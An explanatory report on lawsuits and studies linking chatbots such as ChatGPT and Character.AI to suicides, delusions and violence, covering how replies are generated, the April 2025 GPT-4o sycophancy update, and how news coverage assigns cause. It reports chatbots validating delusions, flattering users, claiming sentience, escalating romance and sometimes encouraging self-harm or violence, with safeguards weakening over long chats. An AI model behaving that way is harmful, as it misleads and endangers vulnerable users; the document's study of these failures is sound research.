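# How technically inaccurate reporting on chatbot harms affects regulation and AI company responses

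## What are the chatbot harm cases, and what would it take to explain them correctly?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Since 2024, families, state attorneys general and journalists have linked chatbots to suicides, delusions, violent attacks and dangerous medical advice, and legislators and AI companies have responded with new laws and product changes. A news story can describe one of these events accurately but explain its cause wrongly, and a law based on that explanation may leave the cause in place. We need evidence to tell whether this has happened, because legislators also use sources other than news stories and have reasons to act that don't depend on a theory of how chatbots work.

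### The main kinds of case

The two best-known cases are teenage suicides. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, a service on which people talk with characters that other users have written. She said her son had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot he knew as "Dany", according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. Character.AI is a companion chatbot, meaning one offered or used for an ongoing personal relationship (legal definitions differ). In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this and several similar suits, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google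 and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement left undecided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, in the first suit of its kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family and became his suicide coach, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

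In the delusion cases, the chatbot allegedly confirmed or deepened a person's false belief. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after ChatGPT apparently agreed that his fears of her spying on him and poisoning him were justified. A California man with bipolar disorder sued in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

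The violence cases concern attacks on other people. A gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had consulted ChatGPT beforehand. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that one woman's suit alleges the chatbot encouraged the shooting, and that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it. In February 2026, a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia, Canada, left eight people dead. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over posts about gun violence, without telling the police.

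A chatbot can give dangerous advice to someone who is neither in crisis nor emotionally attached to it. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

By December 2026, a San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). Eight state attorneys general had filed their own suits on 14 October. Their complaints cover suicide, violence, delusion, medical advice, poor tax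 advice and the collection of children's data, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). A single complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's allegations at the start of a lawsuit, can combine harms that have little in common technically.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

To explain any of these cases, we need to look for a mechanism, the chain of steps by which a chatbot's training, design or use contributes to a harm. It helps to know where a chatbot's replies come from.

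Before anyone uses a chatbot, developers train a model, a very large mathematical function, on a vast quantity of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further steps. The company first trains this base model on examples of ideal replies. It then has the model write replies to prompts, rates them, and adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely and low-rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Preference training means adjusting a model towards replies that people, or models of people, rate highly. It risks producing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

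When a user sends a message, the chatbot's software assembles one long text for the trained model to continue. The text usually starts with hidden instructions from the company, called the system prompt. If the chatbot plays a character, the text also describes that persona. Some chatbots add stored memory, such as notes from earlier chats. The conversation so far follows, including the chatbot's own replies, and the new message comes last. The model uses this text to calculate a probability for each possible next word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same message can produce different replies.

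So an earlier sign of distress affects a reply only if that text includes it. A question that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after such a sign. OpenAI discusses this problem in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). To address it, the company added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that it keeps for a limited time and separately from ordinary memory.

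Long-conversation weakening is a decline in how reliably a model follows its safety training as a conversation grows, even though the model has more context. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, then give an answer that breaks its safeguards many messages later.

Separate, smaller programs called classifiers work alongside the model as filters. They score text for signs of risk, and a high score can block a reply or send the conversation to human reviewers. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers had sometimes underrated the severity of a text and let through replies they should have blocked. So when a chatbot gives a suicidal user a harmful answer, the model may have departed from its training, the filter may have scored the text too low, or both. Retraining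 the model would not fix the filter, nor would a stricter filter make the model less likely to write such an answer.

The same fault can be repaired at different steps, as an episode from April 2025 shows. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company's early assessment was that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check. Memory also made the effect worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Late on Sunday 27 April, engineers changed the text the model received by editing its hidden instructions, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday they began replacing the model itself with the previous version, which took about a day.

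Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so the update cannot explain his case. An older tendency toward sycophancy in the same model might explain it, and OpenAI says its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

Other measures do not change the ordinary model. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and give parents controls over teenagers' accounts. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option for adults to name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its systems and reviewers detect a serious risk. Legislators have added age limits and reminders that the chatbot is not a person. The table sorts the kinds of fix by the step at which they act.

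| Step | Kinds of fix | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Training, including preference training | Retrain the model; change the reward signals; return to an older version | The filters, and the company's rules on alerting anyone |
| Hidden instructions | Rewrite them | The tendencies that training produced |
| Conversation so far | Train and test on long chats; cap their length; suggest breaks | Faults that appear in the first few messages |
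| Stored memory | Restrict it, or add warning signs from earlier chats | Faults that arise within a single chat |
| Persona | Restrict which characters are on offer, or to whom | Replies outside role-play |
| Separate filters | Lower the score that triggers a block; switch to another model | What the original model tends to write |
| The user and people nearby | Age limits; non-human reminders; parental controls; alerts to a relative or the police | The replies themselves |

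### Four questions in every case

A story about one of these cases may answer up to four questions. The questions are easy to confuse because the same chat log (the stored text of a conversation between a user and a chatbot) seems relevant to all of them.

*What did the chatbot write?* A complete log can show this, but plaintiffs and companies each choose which passages to quote in court. The Raines quote replies that they say encouraged their son. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts can be accurate, since a log of several months can contain both kinds of reply.

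The chat log alone is not enough to explain why a chatbot wrote a particular reply. A reply that agrees with a delusion might come from preference training that rewarded agreement, a persona the user had asked for, remembered details of earlier chats, or the length of the conversation. To tell these causes apart, someone has to change one element and run the conversation again, preferably many times, or examine the company's training and test records. Asking the chatbot to explain itself is no substitute, because it generates the explanation in the same way it generated the reply.

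Determining whether the reply *contributed to the harm* requires evidence about the person's health, other influences, the timing, and what would probably have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine's full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, and points to his statements that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. That history is relevant, but it is not enough to rule out a contribution from ChatGPT, because a bad reply may most affect someone already at risk. Nor does a harmful reply shortly before a death prove that the person would have lived without it.

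*What did the company know?* Internal messages, review records and automatic flags can help answer this, though the answer may have little to do with why the model wrote what it did. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious their son's conversations were and did not end them, according to Fortune (2025). Even if that is right, a score in a database does not mean an employee read the conversations. In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees did look at the account. Families allege in newer suits that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer it to the authorities, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this account. If the families are right, the remedy is a different rule about when to call the police, which retraining the model would not provide. In the Florida State University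 case, by contrast, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360.

Some of these questions are legally separate. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege both design defect, which depends on how the product works, and failure to warn, which depends largely on what the company knew or could have known.

### Technical inaccuracy and mismatched fix

A technical inaccuracy is a false or unsupported statement about what a chatbot did, how it works or why it replied as it did. Unsupported statements count because the true mechanism is often unknown when a story appears. A reporter who has only the complaint to go on can accurately write that parents allege a certain cause, whether or not the allegation later proves true. Stating that cause as fact would be a technical inaccuracy, even if it turned out to be correct. Leaving out the mechanism makes a story less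 informative but not inaccurate.

A mismatched fix is a rule or product change that targets a different mechanism from the one the evidence supports. Such a fix may still do some good. For example, a reminder to take a break could help a tired user even when the actual danger is a wrong dose.

An invented example shows how a wrong explanation can lead to a misdirected law. A woman tells a chatbot that her neighbours are poisoning her. For the first week, it suggests that she see a doctor. By the third week, in the same conversation, it agrees with her and helps her plan a confrontation, in which someone is hurt. A newspaper obtains the chat log and quotes it correctly, but says the chatbot picked up the idea from conspiracy forums in its training data. The legislature then orders companies to remove such forums. Later, researchers send the woman's final message to the same model many times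 in new conversations, and it recommends a doctor every time. When they include the three weeks of earlier messages, it agrees with her again. This evidence points to safeguards that weaken over long conversations, perhaps combined with sycophancy, and the new law addresses neither. A rule requiring companies to test their models in conversations of that length would have come much closer to addressing the problem.

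In the example, the newspaper's error leads directly to the law, but real cases may not be so simple. A legislature can pass a law that doesn't fit the problem even when its members have read only accurate stories, because the law is cheap or popular, or because a similar bill already exists elsewhere. A sensible law can also follow an inaccurate story. Showing that a press error misdirected a law or a product change would require evidence that lawmakers or the company relied on the error and would otherwise have chosen differently.

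## What does the evidence say about how chatbots contribute to harm?

Researchers and companies have published a good deal about why chatbots write bad replies, but much less about how those replies affect readers. So the evidence tends to be strongest on how training leads to bad replies and weakest on how those replies contribute to harm.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the best-documented mechanism, because OpenAI publicly explained how it had made one of its models more sycophantic. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that engineers had tested separately. OpenAI says these included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked like an improvement by itself.

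For this update, OpenAI turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into an extra reward signal for reinforcement learning, the stage at which such signals score the model's replies.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why that can matter. Suppose the total score is a weighted sum, R = aP + bU, where P is the main signal's score for a reply, U is the score based on user ratings, and a and b are the weights. A candid reply gets P = 0.8 and U = 0.4, while a flattering one gets P = 0.5 and U = 0.9. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the candid reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. With both weights at 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Developers can therefore train a model to flatter people without intending to, by giving user ratings too much weight.

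In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and its failure to fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up rating records how someone felt about one reply when they read it. If a chatbot tells a man that he has made a great discovery in physics, he may well give it a thumbs-up, but that rating will not reflect what happens to him a month later.

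OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users, as one might expect if people like being agreed with. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company withdrew the April version of ChatGPT, which staff called HH, and went back to one from late March, called GG. But chief executive Sam Altman wrote afterwards that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The rollback removed the worst of the sycophancy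 but left some of it in place.

HH came out after Adam Raine's death, but GG came out roughly two weeks before it. GG could therefore have affected his conversations with ChatGPT, though the dates alone don't show that it did. He had started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, possibly before GG's release.

OpenAI had also been training on users' preferences for longer than its account of the April update might suggest. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted on a blog, describes a method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side, and the company used their choices to train GPT-4o. Early versions trained heavily this way were hardly better at science or reasoning, but they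 did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

There is good evidence that rewarding user approval made GPT-4o more sycophantic, although OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early one. An experiment that trained models on feedback from simulated users, discussed below with the Illinois ban on AI therapy, is also relevant. It is much harder to show that sycophantic replies cause delusions or deaths.

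### Long conversations

When OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, it gave an example but no measurements. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which OpenAI published that October, included some. OpenAI estimated that its latest models responded reliably more than 95% of the time in long conversations that were based on real situations and chosen because it expected models to fail in them. In long conversations where the user asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, the October model was safer than earlier ones, and its safety declined less as the conversation went on. This supports the August admission because it means the earlier models' safeguards did weaken. However, OpenAI designed the test, chose the cases and scored the responses itself.

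Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, found a related weakness when they compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in the same month. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and tailored its advice to the condition, but could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards for long conversations more reliable.

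Missing a pattern is a different failure from the weakening of safety training over a long conversation, in which a model may refuse a request at the fifth message and comply at the five-hundredth. A model that misses patterns may answer every message acceptably but fail to detect that, over three weeks, a user has stopped sleeping, quit a job and begun to fear the neighbours. Training the model to refuse more firmly would do little for that user, who has not asked for anything forbidden.

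OpenAI's safety summaries are short notes about earlier warning signs, meant to give the model context it would otherwise lack. OpenAI reports that in tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, the summaries improved safe-response performance by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Missing context probably caused many of the failures, given how much adding it helped.

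It is less clear why safety training weakens. One plausible reason is that the chatbot's own replies make up more and more of the text the model has to continue. If that text shows the chatbot agreeing with someone for two weeks, more agreement is the likely continuation.

### Inconsistent answers about suicide

Chatbots also give erratic answers to single questions, where the length of the conversation can't be the cause. A team led by Ryan McBain, with members from RAND, Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, tested this in a study published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. Clinicians had sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, from very low to very high. In October 2024 the team asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times, then judged whether each of the 9,000 replies answered directly or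 deflected.

GPT-4o mini, Claude and Gemini did well on questions about suicide at the extremes of risk. GPT-4o mini and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and none of the three ever answered a very-high-risk question directly. In between, the level of risk made little difference. GPT-4o mini directly answered 78% of the high-risk questions and 73% of the low-risk ones, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. The models also differed greatly. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, reports that the odds of a direct answer were about twice as high for Claude as for GPT-4o mini (odds ratio 2.01), and less than a tenth as high for Gemini as for GPT-4o mini (0.09).

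A direct answer can be harmless, though, such as telling a student which US state has the highest suicide rate. And a chatbot that won't say where someone with suicidal thoughts can find help has failed that person, even though the study would count the reply as indirect. GPT-4o mini gave some information too freely, but it also tended to avoid questions about getting help, so instructing it to refuse more often could have made it worse for people who were looking for help.

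McBain told 404 Media that Adam Raine's experience was consistent with the problems in the paper. That may be right, but the test was very different from his situation. The researchers reached the models through cloud services for software developers, so the test didn't include ChatGPT's own hidden instructions, memory or filters. They also used a smaller model than the one behind ChatGPT and asked it isolated questions, whereas Raine's conversations went on for months.

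Other studies in the review suggest similar trouble judging risk. In one using cases of military veterans, chatbots rated the most acute cases as less serious than mental health professionals did, and the least acute as more serious. In another, none of 29 commercial mental health chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. These studies are probably the most direct evidence of bad replies for any of the mechanisms, since researchers controlled the questions and counted the answers. But they tested chatbots from 2025 and earlier, and no suicidal person read the replies.

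### The chat logs of 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from chatbot conversations with 19 users who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some had answered a survey that the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people whom AI has harmed emotionally, and journalists referred several whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion.

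They drew up 28 codes, or labels, for things that a user or a chatbot might write, such as a declaration of romantic interest or a suicidal thought. There were far too many messages to label by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each code, the model read a message and the three before it, then gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers usually counted a score of seven or more as a match.

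By this count, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

Two of the researchers checked the most sensitive messages themselves and confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. In the messages that followed, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. The researchers also confirmed 82 messages with violent thoughts about other people, and report that the chatbot encouraged these in a third of cases. The paper gives this figure as 17% elsewhere, which may be a mistake, since 16.7% is the rate at which the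 chatbot discouraged violence.

The rates that depend on Gemini's labels are rougher. In a random sample of 280 messages, Gemini found 49 matches where a majority of human raters found 25, so it may be overcounting by a wide margin. Two people supplied almost half of all the messages. The paper also gives two overall figures for sycophancy, more than 70% and more than 80% of chatbot messages. Both are hard to interpret because the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it summarised the user's words to signal understanding, which a good therapist also does. Such summaries made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages.

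The study has no comparison group, which is a more serious problem than labeling errors and would remain even if every label were correct. Suppose someone collected logs from another 19 people who had used GPT-4o just as heavily and come to no harm. If the chatbot had flattered them just as often, flattery alone could not explain why the first group became deluded, though it might still have contributed in people who were already vulnerable. Without that comparison, Moore and colleagues can't tell what role flattery played, and they acknowledge that their codes also describe things that happen in ordinary conversations. They also can't estimate how often heavy use ends in delusion.

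The order of messages gives a little evidence about cause and effect. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest itself within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to present itself as sentient. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. A chatbot's declaration of love may keep someone talking, but a person who is already attached to the chatbot will probably talk for longer anyway and invite more such declarations.

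The logs show that chatbots sent these messages to real people, including one who died by suicide while messaging. Of the messages the researchers could trace to a model, GPT-4o accounted for 81% and GPT-5 for 11.8%. The researchers found that GPT-5 still produced sycophantic and delusional replies.

### Memory and role-play

The evidence that stored memory contributes to harm is thin. In its account of the April update, OpenAI acknowledged that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Schechner and colleagues report that some doctors and victims' advocates suspect memory of worsening users' mental health. Their suspicion is reasonable, since memory lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and mirror a person's tone. But Moore and colleagues could not test it because they left out the hidden entries when they processed the exported logs. Those entries typically hold system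 and context messages, which can influence the chatbot's reply. Anyone who reads only the visible part of a chat log has the same difficulty.

Users can also create a kind of memory themselves. One participant asked the chatbot to write a passage that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into successive conversations, revising it over time. Switching off the memory feature would not have prevented this.

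Role-play is risky because words that are harmless in a story can be dangerous when the user takes them as real. Another participant spent a long time writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings after it produced love letters. A third asked it to play a prophet while they wrote mystical texts together, and eventually came to see the chatbot as one of the beings in those texts. In both cases the chatbot was doing roughly what the user had asked, and the problems began when the user stopped treating it as fiction.

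A chatbot can also mistake a sincere statement for play. OpenAI gave the example of someone who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might respond with curiosity and reinforce the idea. Telling the two apart is hard even for people looking for the difference. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to get Gemini to separate role-play from sincere statements. These examples make it plausible that role-play contributes to harm, but they don't measure its effect.

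### Is a chatbot "designed for engagement"?

Lawsuits and news stories often give a broader explanation, that companies design chatbots to keep people using them. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan to kill him, and that OpenAI puts engagement before safety. "Designed for engagement" could refer to quite different accusations: that a company trained its model on users' ratings, that it chose which version to release by how often people came back, or that it wanted people to become dependent.

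OpenAI has confirmed that it trained on user ratings. A rating measures whether someone liked a reply, not how long they stayed, and people can like a short answer and leave. A law that prohibited companies from rewarding models for time spent in conversation would not have applied to the thumbs-up signal in the April update.

The main evidence that OpenAI used return visits in choosing its April update comes from employees. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then tried these out on some users. Four employees told the reporters that the users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going, but was overruled. OpenAI's own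 account is compatible with this. The company says that it looks at usage patterns as well as ratings in such trials, and that it went ahead because of "positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It doesn't say how much return visits counted.

Choosing among finished versions of a model is a weaker influence than training, because it doesn't directly adjust the model towards more visits. But the effect could build up if a company does this at every update. OpenAI remained interested in usage. Schechner and colleagues report that staff could follow GPT-4o's effect on daily users on internal dashboards, and that one person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo that included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use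 of user signals". OpenAI says it has adjusted its training so that those signals don't become too powerful.

There is much less support for the idea that OpenAI set out to make people dependent. The company denies that it aims to hold people's attention, and a spokesperson told the Times that it looks at return visits because they show ChatGPT is useful. The Times reporters wrote that the company destabilised some users "inadvertently". The Decoder, a technology news site, went further in its summary of their article, stating that OpenAI had optimised the chatbot specifically to boost interaction. The company's later decisions are mixed evidence of its intent. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5, which suggests that dependence was not the goal, but it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers when users complained.

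OpenAI's staff knew about the risk. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In early 2025 safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small and not rigorous enough, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was dropped and revived only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. OpenAI seems more likely to have taken a known risk for the sake of growth than to have wanted its users to become dependent, though a court may find that taking the risk is serious enough to make the company liable.

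All of this evidence concerns one company. Companion chatbots may be different because the product is an ongoing relationship. Moore and colleagues cite research that found some companion apps use emotional manipulation when a user tries to end a conversation.

### How common is the harm, and does the chatbot cause it?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week. The last column of the table gives the number of users each percentage represents, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

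| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one kind of sign. The Decoder reported about three million people a week, which looks like the sum of the three rows and would count some people twice.

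The table shows estimates of how many users appear to be in crisis, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot. In a US survey cited by Elbarbary and colleagues, 5.2% of adults, about 13.2 million people, reported serious thoughts of suicide. Some people with such thoughts will tell a chatbot, and the estimates would include them even if ChatGPT helped every one of them.

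It could also miss people who were harmed. Someone who follows a dangerous medication schedule, or who calmly believes he has discovered a new branch of mathematics, may show no sign of crisis.

False positives are also a problem, especially when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose 500 out of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detection system finds 400 of them but wrongly flags just 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people. The system would flag about 700 users, or 0.07%, and more than two in five of them would be mistakes. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

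To estimate how many people a chatbot has harmed, we would take the number of users who suffered an outcome, such as a psychotic episode, and subtract those who would have suffered it without the chatbot. Nobody can observe the second number directly, so researchers usually estimate it from a similar group of people who used the chatbot less or not at all.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But the participants chose how much to use it, and people who are lonely or unwell may talk to a chatbot more.

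Some research also finds benefits. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder who used a therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Elbarbary and colleagues rate that survey as highly open to bias because it relied on users' own accounts. Many reports of harm call for the same caution. A chatbot could easily help some users and harm others, and an average over all users would then hide both effects.

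The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. A support group has collected 250 cases, according to Schechner and colleagues. These are too many cases to be a handful of freak events, but they can't establish how often chatbots contribute to such crises. We don't know how many similar cases never reached a reporter or a support group, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

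Medical records avoid some of these problems because psychiatrists write them for treatment, not for a lawsuit or a newspaper. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), whose work Moore and colleagues cite, searched a large set of Danish psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. This is useful independent confirmation, but a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient mentioned it and the psychiatrist wrote it down. The patients were also already receiving psychiatric care, so their records provide little evidence on whether a chatbot can make a healthy person ill.

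AI companies hold much of the data that would help researchers study these harms. Moore and colleagues want them to share anonymised records of harmful events with independent researchers, and also borderline cases in which the conversation looked worrying but no harm followed. The borderline cases could provide the comparison group that the 19 chat logs lack.

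## What causes do news stories give, and on what evidence?

Reporters usually have less evidence than the researchers who studied the 19 chat logs. They may have a complaint, some screenshots and an interview with a grieving parent, and they still have to give readers some idea of why a person died. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, Chung and Bernier, 2026), a review in JMIR Mental Health, examined the explanations they gave.

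The group searched Google News for phrases such as "ChatGPT suicide" and "AI chatbot psychosis" and screened the first 100 results of each search. They kept 71 of 214 articles. Those 71 were in English or French, came from recognised news outlets, and each described a specific person whose mental health had deteriorated around the time of using a chatbot. Together they covered 36 cases. Two people read every article and used a prepared form to record details including the main cause the article gave, its evidence and its wording. They settled disagreements by discussion.

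The form includes a main cause for 61 of the articles. The cause was the AI's behaviour in 45 of them (74%), the company or its design choices in eight, a failure of regulation or of the platform in two, and mixed or unclear in six.

Articles that give "the AI's behaviour" as a cause mostly describe what the chatbot wrote. An article that says a chatbot encouraged a man's delusion, for example, doesn't explain why it did so. Many articles also left out facts that would have helped readers narrow down the reason. Of the 61 articles, 32 didn't indicate how long the person had been using the chatbot, and 31 didn't indicate how intensively.

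The group also compared each article's evidence with the words it used for cause and effect:

| Main evidence | "Alleged" | "Contributed to" | "Caused" | "Associated with" | Unclear or implicit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs or screenshots | 23 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 34 |
| Family testimony | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Lawsuit or complaint | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Several kinds | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
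| Police or medical report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other or unknown | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| All | 33 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 61 |

"Alleged" was by far the most common wording, and reporters who relied mainly on a lawsuit almost always used it. Only five articles said outright that the chatbot caused the harm. Two of those relied on family testimony, but the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

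Hudon's group had expected many articles to use causal language stronger than their evidence. The table only modestly supports this, since 19 of the 61 articles (31%) used "contributed to" or "caused". It also can't show how many of the 19 overstated their evidence, because the group did not judge the quality of the evidence or check whether the stories were true. In a summary for general readers carried by the technology site Stuff (2026), the group wrote that the media often blame the AI's behaviour "despite limited supporting evidence". That is fair if the claim is that a chatbot's replies led to a death, but less fair to the 34 articles based mainly on chat logs, because a log is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, even if someone chose the excerpts.

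Reporters did worse at mentioning other possible causes. Only four of the 71 articles explicitly noted an alternative explanation, while 57 did not and the other ten have no entry. This figure may make the coverage look more one-sided than it was. Twelve articles reported that the person had a history of mental illness and four more implied it, so some readers learned of this history even if the reporter did not present it as an alternative explanation. Still, 38 articles gave no clear information about the person's psychiatric history.

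Of the 60 articles for which the group recorded whether there was a call for regulation, 51 contained one. The count doesn't distinguish demands for age limits from demands for better testing, so we can't use it to judge whether the proposed rules matched the causes given in the stories.

### Counting articles and counting cases

Most of these figures count articles, so a death that twenty newspapers cover counts twenty times. The review's abstract obscures this by reporting suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases", when the 61 are articles about only 36 cases.

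The share of articles that describe a suicide can differ greatly from the share of cases that are suicides. Of the 61 articles, 36 describe a suicide, counting one about a person who was first hospitalised, and 25 describe something else. If all 36 cases appear among the articles, and articles about the same person agree on what happened, the share of cases depends on how many people the other 25 articles cover. If they cover 25 people, the suicide articles must concern the remaining 11, and suicides make up 31% of cases. If they cover only ten, the suicide articles concern the other 26, and suicides make up 72%. The published figure of 57%, which leaves out the person who was first hospitalised, is compatible with both. The group has released its dataset, so someone could work out the actual share of cases.

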